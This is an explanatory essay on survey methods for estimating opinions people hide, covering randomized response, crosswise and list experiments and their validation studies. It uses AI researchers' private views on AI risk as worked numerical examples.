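Braghieri also asked how much a listener can still learn from distorted statements. If everybody exaggerates by the same amount, a listener who knows the amount loses no information. Students with private scores of 3, 5 and 7 who all add 2 points will say 5, 7 and 9, and the listener can subtract 2. Readers of recommendation letters similarly discount routine praise. But information is lost when some people exaggerate more than others because they care more about their image. If only the first student adds 2 points, the first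 and second will both say 5, and the listener can't tell them apart.

Braghieri measured this loss with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one fact reduces uncertainty about another. By this measure, a fairly small rate of misstatement can remove a good deal of information. Suppose half of a group are worried and half are not. An answer that always reveals which half someone belongs to provides one bit of information, but an answer that is wrong 11% of the time, for worried and unworried people alike, provides only about half a bit.

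In the first round, public answers carried 25% to 50% less information than private ones about students' backgrounds and about choices they made with real money. Orlando gives a range of 30% to 50% in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Braghieri's university about the published study. Even listeners who know exactly how speaking publicly distorts answers can't recover the lost information.

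Real listeners do worse. Braghieri paid other students to predict the results of the first round, and they judged the average distortion fairly well. But most didn't realise that how much people adjusted their answers depended mainly on their political leaning. They also greatly overestimated how much agreeing with certain statements in public revealed about a speaker's politics.

Random assignment shows that exposure changed the answers, but not why. Some students may have feared disapproval, and others may have been polite. An investigator can learn more about the motive by varying how popular a view seems. Fiorin describes an experiment in which participants could earn a bonus by authorising a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. They were less likely to accept if they expected the surveyor to observe their choice. This difference disappeared when participants came to believe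 that Donald Trump was more popular, either because of the experiment or because he had won the election. Carelessness and promises of confidentiality wouldn't explain this change, so fear of disapproval is the more likely cause.

### How far a gap should change one's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should shift an investigator's opinion. Suppose everyone in a laboratory publicly agrees that AI risk is grave, or that it is negligible. The investigator considers three explanations: members are complying, they have sincerely absorbed the group's view, or they reached it independently. The starting probabilities below and the chances of finding a gap under each explanation are invented. The investigator has matched the people, question and date across the anonymous and public statements, but there is still a 20% chance that tact, confidentiality or bad luck produces a gap when nobody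 is complying.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of finding a gap | Probability after a gap | Probability after no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 30% | 80% | 63% | 10% |
| Absorbed influence | 30% | 20% | 16% | 39% |
| Independent judgement | 40% | 20% | 21% | 52% |

The overall chance of a gap is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38. Compliance contributes 0.24 of this, so its probability after a gap is 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or 63%. The overall chance of no gap is 0.62, of which compliance contributes 0.06, so its probability after no gap is about 10%. (The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

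Finding no gap cuts the probability of compliance by two thirds. But the probability that the group influenced its members in either way (the sum of the first two rows) falls only from 60% to 48%. Someone who suspected the laboratory of groupthink should therefore stop accusing its members of pretending, but has little reason to stop suspecting that the group influenced them.

The result also depends on how well the investigator matched the two sets of answers. If they came from different people answering different questions in different years, a gap might turn up 60% of the time even when nobody was complying. Finding one would then raise the probability of compliance only from 30% to 36%.

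## How can a survey count views that people will not admit to?

People may doubt that their written answers are private, as most of Asch's latecomers did. Asking them directly for their views can therefore produce sensitivity bias, the error that arises when people fear how someone would react to the truth. Since the 1960s, survey researchers have tried to reduce this error with indirect questions, which let them estimate what share of a group holds a view without learning any one person's view.

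Zhou (2019) distinguishes three ways of hiding an answer. Randomized response masks it with random noise, a list experiment adds it to other answers, and an endorsement experiment uses people's evaluations of something else as evidence of it.

The examples below use 1,000 AI researchers, 200 of whom hold a view they would rather not admit to. In some workplaces that view might be that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, and in others that the danger is negligible, but the arithmetic is the same either way.

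### Warner's spinner

Stanley Warner's *Randomized Response* introduced the survey method of that name in 1965. The method uses a chance device to hide what any one answer means. Warner reasoned that people would cooperate more if their answers revealed less. In his design, people who hold the sensitive view belong to group A and everyone else to group B. The interviewer gives the respondent a spinner that points to A with probability p and to B otherwise. The respondent spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only "yes" or "no" to whether it points to their own group.

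Suppose p is 0.7. Of the 200 researchers who hold the view, about 140 will say "yes". So will about 240 of the other 800, because the spinner points to B 30% of the time. In general, if π is the true share,

share saying "yes" = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

The investigator knows p and the share saying "yes", and can solve for π:

estimate of π = (share saying "yes" − (1 − p)) ÷ (2p − 1)

In this example, the calculation gives (0.38 − 0.30) ÷ 0.40 = 0.20, the true share. A single "yes" is much weaker evidence about the person who gave it, because only 140 of the 380 people who say "yes" (37%) hold the view, compared with 20% of the whole group.

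Hiding the answers makes the estimate less certain. With n respondents, its variance is

π(1 − π) ÷ n + p(1 − p) ÷ (n(2p − 1)²)

The first term is part of the variance in any survey that draws a random sample. The spinner adds the second term, which is about eight times as large in this example. An investigator can reduce the second term by choosing a p closer to 1, but each answer then reveals more about the respondent's view. The margins below extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, where the standard error is the square root of the variance. Ranges calculated this way would include the true share in about 95 of 100 repeated surveys.

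| p | Chance that someone who says "yes" holds the view | Chance that someone who says "no" holds it | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27% | 14% | ±15.4 |
| 0.7 | 37% | 10% | ±7.5 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 6% | ±4.8 |
| 0.9 | 69% | 3% | ±3.4 |
| 1 (a direct question) | 100% | 0% | ±2.5 |

At p = 0.5 the answers would contain no information at all, because both groups would say "yes" half the time.

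Warner also worked out when the extra noise is worth accepting. He compared the two methods by mean squared error, which combines random error with bias, for 1,000 respondents of whom 60% belong to group A. If 10% of group A deny belonging when asked directly, the spinner with p = 0.7 has 40% of the direct question's error. If only 5% deny it, the spinner has 36% more error than the direct question. Both results assume that everyone answers truthfully when using the spinner.

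The design handles yes-or-no questions, but researchers usually state AI risk as a probability. Warner suggested dividing incomes into five bands and asking a separate randomized question about each. An investigator could do the same with bands of probability, such as "below 1%" and "above 20%". However, Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015) reviewed half a century of technical improvements to randomized response in *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* and found surprisingly few applications.

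### Birthdays instead of spinners

Later versions replace the spinner with something respondents already know. DRZE's *Randomized response*, a page from a German bioethics reference centre, describes a doping survey that used a forced-response design. People whose mothers were born between January and April answered "yes" regardless of the truth, and everyone else answered honestly. The scientists didn't know any mother's birthday, but they knew how common births are in those months.

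If that share is a third, the same instructions would have 333 of the 1,000 researchers say "yes" regardless of their views and the rest answer honestly. The share saying "yes" would be 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.2), or 0.467, and the investigator would recover the true share from (0.467 − 0.333) ÷ 0.667 = 0.20. The margin of error is ±4.6 points, smaller than with Warner's spinner at p = 0.7.

This design gets part of that precision by protecting only people who say "yes". Anyone who says "no" certainly doesn't hold the view. That may not matter for doping, since few people want to hide that they are clean, but a researcher whose colleagues are worried about AI risk may well want to hide being unworried. The investigator can protect both answers by asking each person to roll a die and say "yes" on a 1, "no" on a 6, and the truth on any other number.

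Forced answers also require some people to say something false about themselves. In the birthday version, about 267 of the 800 researchers who don't hold the view would have to say they do. If 27 of them said "no" instead, the estimate would fall from 20% to 16%.

The crosswise model avoids this by never asking for a "yes". Respondents see a sensitive statement next to a harmless one, such as "My mother was born in January, February or March". They report only whether their two answers are the same (both true or both false) or different. If the sensitive statement were true for 20% of respondents and a quarter of mothers were born in those months, the share reporting "same" would be (0.2 × 0.25) + (0.8 × 0.75) = 0.65. Applying Warner's formula to this share with p = 0.25 gives the original 20%, with a margin of ±5.9 points. *When to Protect* notes that the model is mathematically identical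 to one version of randomized response.

Neither "same" nor "different" is an obviously safe answer, which helps when people disagree about what is embarrassing. But respondents who answer at random pull the estimate towards 50%. If 100 of the 1,000 did so, the estimate would be (0.9 × 20%) + (0.1 × 50%) = 23%, and an investigator might mistake the extra three points for views people had hidden.

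### Counting items on a list

In a list experiment, the respondent needs no device and gives no false answers. *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* (Blair and Imai, 2012) describes one from a 1991 survey of racial prejudice in the United States. Interviewers read one random group a list of three things that sometimes make people angry: a higher petrol tax, million-dollar salaries for athletes, and companies that pollute. Another random group heard the same three and a fourth, "a black family moving next door to you". Respondents said only how many upset them.

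Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the extra item should account for any difference in their counts:

estimated share = average count with the sensitive item − average count without it

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) reprints the counts from a survey about Kenya's 2007 election. One group of 622 people heard a list of four ordinary campaign experiences, such as seeing posters where they lived, and said how many they had had. The average was 1.73. A second group of 653 also heard "You received money from a party or politician" and averaged 1.93. The difference suggests that 20% received money. A third group of 569 instead heard an extra item about having voted for someone because of such a payment. Their average was 1.96, which suggests that 23% had done so.

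Anyone who sells a vote receives something for it, so the estimate for selling a vote (23%) should not be higher than the estimate for receiving something (20%). The difference is probably due to chance, since each estimate has a margin of error of about ±10 points.

### What a list experiment assumes

Blair and Imai identify two assumptions behind the subtraction. The first is that adding the sensitive item doesn't change how many of the other items people count. Respondents may lie about those items, provided they would tell the same lies with either list. The second is that people who see the sensitive item answer truthfully about it.

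The assumption about the other items can fail because respondents compare the items with one another. Suppose a list asks which developments worry the respondent, including spam written by AI. Spam may seem too trivial to count next to "human extinction caused by AI". If 25 of the 500 people with the longer list left it out for this reason, the average count would drop by 0.05 and the estimate would fall from 20% to 15%. Blair and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials* mention that some respondents may also report a low number to make it clear that they aren't counting the sensitive item.

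Blair and Imai offer a test for such changes. If the assumptions hold, an extra item either leaves a person's count unchanged or raises it by one. Suppose 10% of people answer "none" to the short list and 15% answer "none" to the long one. The implied share of people who hold the sensitive view and accept none of the other items is 10% − 15%, or minus 5%. The test is whether chance could plausibly explain a negative share that large. A faulty list can still pass if some people's counts rise while others' fall, or if the sample is too small to reveal the problem.

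People are most likely to misreport the sensitive item when the count no longer hides it. In a ceiling effect, someone who accepts every item on the longer list would reveal the sensitive view by answering truthfully, so they may report one fewer. A floor effect occurs when hardly anyone accepts the ordinary items. Even a count of one then suggests that the person holds the sensitive view, so they may report zero. Both errors make the sensitive view look rarer than it is. If ten of the 500 people with the longer list reported one fewer item than they accept, the estimate would fall by two percentage points.

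The floor can also distort the estimate upwards, because an answer of "none" reveals that the respondent rejects the sensitive statement. In a laboratory where everyone is expected to worry about AI, an unworried researcher might therefore report one item instead of none.

Endorsement experiments measure a sensitive view without asking about it. One random half of the researchers might rate a proposal for compulsory safety tests on a five-point scale, while the other half rate the same proposal after reading that a particular organisation supports it. The organisation could be one that warns of extinction or one that dismisses the danger. If average support is 3.4 without the endorsement and 3.0 with it, respondents apparently think poorly of the organisation. But the result doesn't show how many people hold that view. The drop of 0.4 could come from a few people with strong feelings or many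 with mild ones, and some respondents may have inferred from the endorsement that the proposal is stricter than it sounds.

### What secrecy costs in precision

Suppose the list experiment splits the 1,000 researchers into two groups of 500, and counts of the ordinary items have a variance of 1. If holding the sensitive view is unrelated to the other items, the sensitive item adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the variance in the group that sees it.

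| Method | Standard error | 95% margin, in percentage points | Respondents needed for a ±2.5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0126 | ±2.5 | 1,000 |
| Warner's spinner, p = 0.7 | √(0.38 × 0.62 ÷ (1,000 × 0.4²)) = 0.0384 | ±7.5 | about 9,200 |
| List experiment | √(1 ÷ 500 + 1.16 ÷ 500) = 0.0657 | ±12.9 | about 27,000 |

The list does worst because only half the respondents see the sensitive item, and answers to the other items add noise. Blair and colleagues find a smaller but still large loss of precision under conditions typical of past studies. They calculate that a list estimate has about 14 times the variance of a direct one when the true share is 50%.

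A direct question can give a wrong estimate with a small margin of error. If 80 of the 200 researchers denied their view, the direct estimate would be 12%, give or take two points, and a larger sample would only make the investigator more confident in it. The indirect methods have smaller errors on average once the direct question's bias passes a threshold, which in this example is about 3.7 points for Warner's spinner (37 of the 200 denying their view) and about 6.5 points for the list.

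Proving that people hide their views takes much stronger evidence than improving the estimate of how many hold them. Showing sensitivity bias means comparing a list experiment with a direct question, and the noise in the list estimate makes the comparison noisy too. Blair and colleagues calculate that a study with 1,000 respondents has an 80% chance of detecting the bias only if it is at least 16 percentage points. Even with 2,000 respondents, the chance of detecting a 10-point bias is well below 80%, and most of the biases they found were smaller than 10 points.

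Rare views are especially hard to count. A list experiment in *Exposure to wartime sexual violence in Bosnia and Herzegovina* estimated that 2.4% of people had suffered such violence themselves, with a 95% interval from −5.4% to 10.2%. Since a share can't be negative, the interval covers everything from no victims to about one person in ten. A list experiment on a view held by 2% of AI researchers would have the same difficulty.

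### Getting more from the same respondents

Investigators can recover some precision by choosing ordinary items so that people who accept one tend to reject another, which makes their counts vary less. A list for AI researchers might include both "Conferences accept too many papers" and "Conferences accept too few papers", since almost nobody will agree with both. Blair and colleagues report that following advice of this kind can cut the variance by 40% to 55%. Pairing items this way also means that fewer respondents will accept every item on the list. Taken to the extreme, though, it would remove the protection, because if everyone accepted exactly two ordinary items, a count of three would reveal that the respondent had also accepted the sensitive one.

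A double list experiment gives each respondent two lists of ordinary items, with the sensitive item added to one of them at random. Everyone is therefore in the treatment group for one list and the control group for the other, as *Can you repeat the question?* explains. Averaging the two estimates roughly halves the variance, which would reduce the margin in the example from ±12.9 to about ±9.1 points. The two estimates should be similar, so researchers can also check one against the other.

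Known totals can help even more. Blair and colleagues cite a study of an American ballot measure that used the official vote count to reduce a list's variance by 88%. Investigators have no such count of researchers' private views on AI.

They can, however, ask everyone a direct question as well. Aronow, Coppock and colleagues (2015), in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence*, take everyone who admits to the sensitive view at their word and use the list only to look for it among the rest:

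estimate = share who admit it + (share who don't × list difference among those who don't)

Suppose 120 of the 200 researchers who hold the view admit it. The remaining 880 people include the 80 who are hiding it, so the list difference among them should be 80 ÷ 880, or 0.091. The combined estimate is 0.12 + (0.88 × 0.091) = 0.20. Its margin of error is about ±12.0 points, only slightly better than ±12.9, because the list is still needed for most of the sample.

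Aronow and colleagues' estimator improves precision more when more people admit to the view. In a survey of 500 people on the online platform Mechanical Turk, 66% said directly that the United States should develop nuclear power, and the estimator cut the variance of the list estimate by 67%. Only 11% said directly that public schools should bar Muslims from teaching, and for that question the variance fell by 15%.

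The method assumes that people may falsely deny the sensitive view but never falsely claim it, which Aronow and colleagues call monotonicity. Asking both questions also lets researchers test this assumption. If it holds, everyone who says "yes" directly should count the sensitive item when given the longer list, so the average counts for the two lists should differ by exactly 1 in this group. For people who said they watched the news channel CNN, the difference was 0.70. Aronow and colleagues suspect that some respondents claimed to watch CNN to make a good impression. Across their survey and a repeat of it, 6 of 20 such tests failed.

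A test can also miss a problem because the sample is too small. If 200 people say "yes" directly and a fifth of them are lying, the test has only about a 30% chance of detecting it. With 800 people, the chance is about 80%.

Asking both questions creates a further problem, because the first can affect answers to the second. When the list came first, respondents whose list included CNN were 13 percentage points more likely to say afterwards that they watched it than those whose list did not, and the same thing happened in the repeat survey. Aronow and colleagues recommend putting the questions in a random order.

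### When some people hide a yes and others hide a no

Investigators developed most of these techniques for topics such as prejudice and drug use, where they expect everyone to hide the same answer. AI researchers may hide different answers depending on where they work. Suppose an investigator asks the 1,000 members of a field whether AI catastrophe is a serious risk. Half of them work where alarm about AI is unwelcome, and half work where it is expected.

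| | Unwelcome | Expected | Whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Privately say yes | 200 (40%) | 300 (60%) | 500 (50%) |
| Misstate their view when asked directly | 80 hide a yes | 80 hide a no | 160 |
| Say yes when asked directly | 120 (24%) | 380 (76%) | 500 (50%) |

The direct question gives the correct total of 50%, although 160 people have misstated their view. A list experiment that worked perfectly would give the same figure. An investigator who compared the two would conclude that the topic isn't sensitive, and would greatly overestimate how much the two kinds of workplace disagree. Warner's 1965 calculations include a similar case, in which the population is evenly split and both sides lie equally often, so the direct question has no bias and the spinner only adds noise.

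The combined estimator gives the wrong result here. It counts all 500 people who say "yes" directly as worried, including the 80 who are pretending, and adds the 80 worried people among the other 500, for a total of 58%. The test also fails, because only 420 of the 500 people who say "yes" directly would count the item on the list, which makes the expected difference 0.84 instead of 1. The investigator might well discard the list as faulty, even though the list worked and the false answers came from the direct question.

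Hatz and Randahl (2024) call this problem non-uniform polarity. In *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups*, they simulated list experiments with 2,000 respondents each, a quarter of whom truly had the sensitive trait. Some respondents were inclined to hide that they had it, and the others to hide that they didn't. Although nobody lied on the list, Aronow and colleagues' test consistently rejected the assumptions once the smaller group made up about 25% of the sample. The combined estimator was too high, and the apparent sensitivity bias shrank quickly towards zero as the smaller group grew. The plain difference in means remained unbiased throughout.

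Aronow and colleagues had warned that their assumption could fail this way, for example if moderates feel pressure to support Muslim teachers in liberal areas and to oppose them in conservative ones. Hatz and Randahl add that researchers who mistake such a result for a failed experiment may never publish it, so published studies could understate how often this happens. The worry is reasonable, but their evidence comes from simulations, and they acknowledge that no study has yet shown opposed biases in a real population with statistical confidence.

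They advise deciding in advance which groups might face different pressures, and analysing those groups separately. In the example, the combined estimator gives the right answer of 40% for the workplaces where alarm is unwelcome. It also gives the right answer for the other workplaces if the investigator reverses the statement and looks for people who are secretly unworried. The investigator would have to ask respondents about their workplace. This can identify people in a small field, though an indirect question would still hide their view.

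Splitting the sample also makes the estimates noisier. With 250 people per list in each kind of workplace, a plain list estimate has a margin of error of about ±19 points. If 40% held the view and 24% admitted to it, the investigator would need to detect a difference of 16 points. That would take roughly 1,000 respondents in each kind of workplace, by Blair and colleagues' calculation.

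## Do these techniques work, and how much do people hide?

Researchers can test a survey technique by using it where they already know the truth, for instance from an election result, an official record or a game in which they can detect cheating. Few have done so. Most studies instead compare one technique with another, and assume that the one that gives the higher estimate of how many people hold an embarrassing view is more accurate.

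### A referendum with a known result

In November 2011, Mississippi voted on a constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. In a poll taken the day before, 44% of likely voters said they would oppose the amendment, but 57.6% voted against it. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2015) telephoned 2,655 people who, according to public records, had voted that day, and tested four ways of asking about the amendment.

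In the 19 counties studied, 65.3% of voters had rejected the measure. When interviewers asked directly, 30% of respondents said they had voted "no" and 45% said "yes", while most of the rest said they didn't know. Among those who reported a vote, opposition was 40%, about 25 points below the actual result.

For the randomized response question, people tossed a coin and said "yes" if it landed heads or if they had voted "yes". About 32% of those who answered said "no". The coin should have turned half of the true "no" answers into "yes", so the estimated "no" vote is twice that, or 63%. A list experiment gave an estimate of 44%, with a 95% interval from 31% to 57%. In an endorsement experiment, interviewers told half the respondents that the state's governor had campaigned for the amendment, and measured whether this lowered their opinion of him.

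| Method | Average error in the "no" vote across counties, in percentage points | Respondents who gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | −24.9 | 19% |
| List experiment | −18.0 | 2% |
| Endorsement experiment | +2.8 | under 1% |
| Randomized response | +1.5 | 13% |

Rosenfeld and colleagues wanted places where people had something to hide, so they chose counties where the "no" vote was surprisingly high given how well the Republican candidate for governor had done. An error of 25 points is therefore not typical of surveys, or even of Mississippi. Only about 5% of the people they tried to reach took part, and opponents of the amendment may have been less willing to talk. But that would have affected all four methods, so it can't easily explain why their results differed so much.

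Randomized response did well even though some people seem to have ignored the instructions. When interviewers asked how a practice toss had landed, 65% of those who answered said heads. If some respondents never tossed a coin, the estimate could fall to 55%, which is still closer to the truth than the estimate from the direct question. The list experiment failed Blair and Imai's test for faulty lists, which may explain part of its error.

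### When honest people count as cheats

An estimate can be close to the truth because its errors cancel out. To check for this, an investigator has to know the truth about each respondent, or at least about separate groups. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, obtained this information by giving people a chance to cheat. They recruited 6,505 Americans on Mechanical Turk and offered a $2 bonus for success in one of two dice games.

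In one game, players privately predicted the roll of a digital die and then reported whether they had been right. Nobody could catch an individual cheating, but only a sixth of players should have predicted correctly, so the number of extra "winners" showed that about 25% had cheated. In the other game, where players won by rolling a six and the computer recorded the roll, about 5% cheated. Höglinger and Jann then asked players whether they had been honest, using either a direct question or one of three kinds of randomized response.

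Direct questioning put cheating at under 5% in the prediction game, because only 10% of the cheats admitted it. Two of the indirect methods did little better. The crosswise model, in which people say only whether their answers to two questions are the same, gave an estimate of about 15%. That seems a clear improvement, since almost 30% of cheats now admitted what they had done. But the method also counted 10.7% of the honest players as cheats:

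(0.25 × 30%) + (0.75 × 10.7%) = 7.5% + 8.0% = 15.5%

About half of the estimate therefore came from people who hadn't cheated. In the game with recorded rolls, the direct question was accurate, but the crosswise model overestimated cheating by about 8 percentage points because it counted 11.9% of the honest players as cheaters.

Random answers pull a crosswise estimate towards 50%, so they would produce errors like these. If 22% of honest players had answered at random, the method would have counted about 11% of honest players as cheats. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022), in *More than random responding*, defend the method and argue that random answers don't account for all of its apparent success. Such errors are still a serious risk when a view is rare. Suppose 5% of AI researchers privately think the danger of catastrophe is negligible, and all of them say so when asked directly. If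 the crosswise model misclassified 11% of everyone else, it would give an estimate of 15.5%, and an investigator might conclude that one researcher in ten was hiding a lack of concern. The same error could just as easily make researchers appear to be hiding alarm.

Höglinger and Jann also asked about shoplifting and tax evasion, where they didn't know the true answers. All three indirect methods gave higher estimates than the direct question. Someone who saw only these results and assumed that higher estimates were more accurate would have concluded that all three methods worked.

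### Careless counting and alarming instructions

Patrick Kuhn and Nick Vivyan (2022) checked list experiments in a similar way. They asked people in the United Kingdom and New Zealand about voting in the 2017 elections and obtained separate measures of whether those people had really voted, according to Poliscidata's *List Experiments Can Be Less Accurate Than Direct Questions on Turnout*. They could then measure the list's error rate separately for voters and non-voters. The list was significantly less accurate than asking directly. In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on misreporting, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) say the likely reason is that some people gave a plausible number without properly counting.

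The effect of careless counting depends on how people choose their number. People who pick at random from 0 to 4 on a four-item list, and from 0 to 5 on a five-item list, will average 2 and 2.5. The difference of 0.5 makes it look as though 50% of them hold the sensitive view. People who always say "2" have the same average on both lists, which makes it look as though none of them do. If the true share is 20% and a tenth of respondents are careless, the estimate will be 23% if the careless ones answer at random and 18% if they always say "2".

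Bursztyn and colleagues know of only one other study that has checked a list experiment against the truth about each respondent. It asked Ugandan firms about tax evasion. About 18% of the firms that reported evasion through the list were honest taxpayers, compared with 5% of those that reported it when interviewers asked directly.

Randomized response can also fail because people refuse to give the answer that chance assigns to them. Leslie John and colleagues (2018) ran experiments in which people could cheat while grading their own tests or lie about where they were, and then asked them about it. Randomized response underestimated both, and its estimate for lying about location was below zero. Refusals can make an estimate negative. Suppose the instructions require a third of respondents to say "yes" whatever the truth, but only a quarter of all respondents say "yes." The estimate is then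 (0.25 − 0.333) ÷ 0.667, or about −12%.

John and colleagues found that randomized response made questions seem more sensitive, which may have put people on their guard. A researcher who has to roll a die before answering a question about AI risk might likewise become suspicious about who is asking. Clearer instructions may not help much. In experiments by Elisabeth Coutts and Ben Jann, more than 79% of respondents said they had completely understood the technique, but fewer than 23% trusted it to keep them anonymous.

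Bursztyn and colleagues compared 17 randomized response estimates with the true figures and found that they ranged from below zero to more than twice the true figure. The method worked in Mississippi, but that doesn't show that it usually works.

### Three decades of list experiments

Investigators can seldom check answers against the truth, but they can see how far list experiments and direct questions disagree. Blair and colleagues tried to find every list experiment that anyone had conducted by the end of 2017, published or not. They found 487, in 154 papers. Their analysis covers the 264 for which they had both a list estimate and a direct one, and for which the original researchers expected misreporting in a particular direction. For each, they calculated

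estimated bias = direct estimate − list estimate

A negative figure means fewer people admit to something when asked directly, and a positive figure means more people claim it. Blair and colleagues then averaged the results by subject, giving more weight to precise studies. The last column below shows the range where they expect the middle half of true biases to fall, since the amount of misreporting varies between surveys.

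| Subject | Expected error | Studies | Average bias, in points (95% interval) | Middle half of biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote buying | Too few admit it | 19 | −8 (−13 to −4) | −14 to −3 |
| Voter turnout | Too many claim it | 10 | +7 (−1 to +14) | 0 to +13 |
| Racial prejudice | Too few admit it | 9 | +4 (−2 to +9) | +1 to +7 |
| Religious prejudice | Too few admit it | 12 | −1 (−7 to +4) | −5 to +2 |
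| Prejudice against gay people | Too few admit it | 16 | −1 (−8 to +6) | −8 to +6 |
| Acceptance of gay people | Too many claim it | 5 | −2 (−19 to +14) | −12 to +8 |
| Criticism of authoritarian rulers | Too few admit it | 13 | −8 (−16 to 0) | −16 to 0 |
| Support for authoritarian rulers | Too many claim it | 21 | +14 (+7 to +21) | +5 to +24 |
| All subjects | Too few admit it | 196 | −4 (−5 to −2) | −11 to +4 |
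| All subjects | Too many claim it | 68 | +12 (+8 to +15) | +3 to +20 |

These figures come from the article's summary table because some of those in its text are wrong. For example, the text gives the plausible range of bias in a survey on racial prejudice as −16 to +16 points, but the correct range is about −5 to +13. A later correction notice, *Errata*, lists eleven mistakes, including this one, and none of them changes a conclusion.

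The clearest evidence of misreporting comes from questions about authoritarian rulers, where respondents may fear prison. People also conceal that they sold their votes. Blair and colleagues found less hidden prejudice than they expected. They suggest that people may have answered honestly, or that the lists didn't hide individual answers well enough for people to admit more prejudice.

The averages are less certain than they look in the table. Blair and colleagues had to assume that the list and the direct question used equivalent wording and reached the same kind of people. They also heard from many scholars who had "not found anything" with a list experiment and never published the results, which could make the published biases too large. But list experiments are so noisy that small biases are hard to detect. Blair and colleagues think their results rule out average biases of 10 to 15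 points on most subjects, but not smaller ones.

### How large the bias must be

Because list estimates are so noisy, a biased direct question can still come closer to the truth. Blair and colleagues work out where the balance tips. If the list itself is unbiased, it has the smaller typical error when

bias of the direct question > √(variance of the list − variance of the direct question)

With 2,000 respondents and a view that half of them hold, the standard errors are about 4.09 points for the list and 1.10 for the direct question, so the threshold is √(4.09² − 1.10²), or 3.9 points. With 1,000 respondents it is 5.6 points, which *Errata* corrects from 5.5. Standard errors halve when the sample quadruples, so the same calculation extends to other sample sizes. The last column scales Blair and colleagues' figure of 16 points for 1,000 respondents in the same way, to show the bias that an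 investigator would have an 80% chance of detecting.

| Respondents | Bias above which a list is closer to the truth | Bias that a study would probably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 11 points | 32 points |
| 500 | 8 points | 23 points |
| 1,000 | 5.6 points | 16 points |
| 2,000 | 3.9 points | 11 points |
| 4,000 | 2.8 points | 8 points |

By this standard, many researchers have used lists when they should have asked directly. In 98 of the 264 studies, a direct question would probably have given a more accurate estimate. Another 107 studies were large enough for a list to improve the estimate but too small to show reliably that people were hiding anything. Only 59 were large enough for both.

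Comparing groups is harder still. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment with 2,000 respondents would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if their true views differed by more than 20 percentage points. This would be a problem for anyone using the method to find out whether company researchers are privately more worried than academics.

Some ways of increasing privacy don't add noise. Investigators can hold a secret ballot, let people fill in a form alone, or play the questions through headphones so bystanders can't hear. In a Norwegian experiment that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, 4.2% of people falsely claimed to have voted when an interviewer telephoned, compared with 2.8% on a web form. These measures help if respondents are worried about the interviewer or the people around them, but not if they distrust whoever holds the data.

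### How most people can lie while the average barely moves

The review by Bursztyn and colleagues makes misreporting look much more serious. It included only studies that could check each person's answer against a record or another measure of the truth. In the Ugandan study, 85% of the firms that evaded tax denied it. In studies of social security fraud and cheating, direct questions also detected less than half of the real amount. Errors were much smaller on some topics. Over five decades of Norwegian elections, people's answers about whether they had voted matched the official register 96% of the time.

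These results are compatible with Blair and colleagues' modest averages, partly because the two reviews often express the problem differently. If nobody falsely claims a view, then

points missing from the direct estimate = share who hold the view × share of them who deny it

An average bias of 4 points could mean that most people with a rare view hide it, or that a few people with a common view do. If 5% of people hold a view and 80% of them deny it, the direct estimate is 4 points too low. The same is true if 50% hold the view and 8% of them deny it.

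The reviews also cover different subjects. Official records exist mostly for things people do, such as evading tax, and admitting to these can lead to a fine or worse. Much of Blair and colleagues' material concerns attitudes, which official records don't cover. Telling a pollster something unpopular is usually much less risky, except in dictatorships, where the attitudes in their collection show the largest bias.

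Blair and colleagues may also have underestimated the bias, because they had to treat list experiments as the truth. In Mississippi, the direct question put the "no" vote at 40% and the list put it at 44%, so their formula would give a bias of 4 points, but the direct question was actually off by 25. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that lists also can't reveal what people don't want to admit even to themselves. Careless answers can have the opposite effect and create the appearance of bias where none exists, as the dice games showed for the crosswise model.

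Blair and colleagues' averages for attitudes are probably the more relevant evidence for AI risk, since a researcher's estimate of the danger is an opinion and no law forbids it. But the Mississippi result is a good reason not to treat those averages as upper limits.

### A poll with very large gaps

Some pollsters report much bigger differences. The *Social Pressure Index* (2024), from the Massachusetts think tank Populace, compares what Americans say in an ordinary poll with what list experiments suggest they privately believe. Populace tested 64 statements with the polling company YouGov. According to Axios' *America's secret opinions*, 19,879 people took part.

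| Statement | Agree when asked directly | Agree according to the list |
|---|---|---|
| We live in a mostly fair society | 37% | 7% |
| I trust the government to tell me the truth | 22% | 4% |
| I have confidence in the Supreme Court | 36% | 21% |
| I support defunding the police (Democrats only) | 27% | 3% |
| Society is better off when individuals, not experts, make decisions | 67% | 75% |

Populace treats these gaps as people misrepresenting their views. If that is right, Americans exaggerate how fair their society is by 30 points, about twice as much as people exaggerate their support for authoritarian rulers in the average study. A bias that large is possible, since Blair and colleagues would expect the occasional survey to show overreporting of up to 36 points. But when asked directly, 63% of respondents didn't agree that society is mostly fair, and 78% didn't say they trusted the government.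 People who privately share these views have little obvious reason to hide them from a pollster.

Chance could explain some of the gaps but not the largest. If all 19,879 people had answered the list questions for a statement, the list estimate would have a margin of error of about ±2.5 points, assuming a list typical of those in Blair and colleagues' collection. A small demographic group might have only 1,000 people, which would raise the margin to about ±11 points. Axios notes that the usual margins of error don't apply to the results. Headlines also tend to feature the statements with the largest gaps, out of 64. If nobody had hidden anything and each gap had a standard error of 3 points, the largest gap would still typically be about 8 points.

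Careless counting isn't enough to explain the gap on fairness either. People who always give the same number pull the estimate towards zero, but about 80% of respondents would have to do this to turn 37% into 7%. If that many had, the list estimate of agreement with another statement could not have reached 75%.

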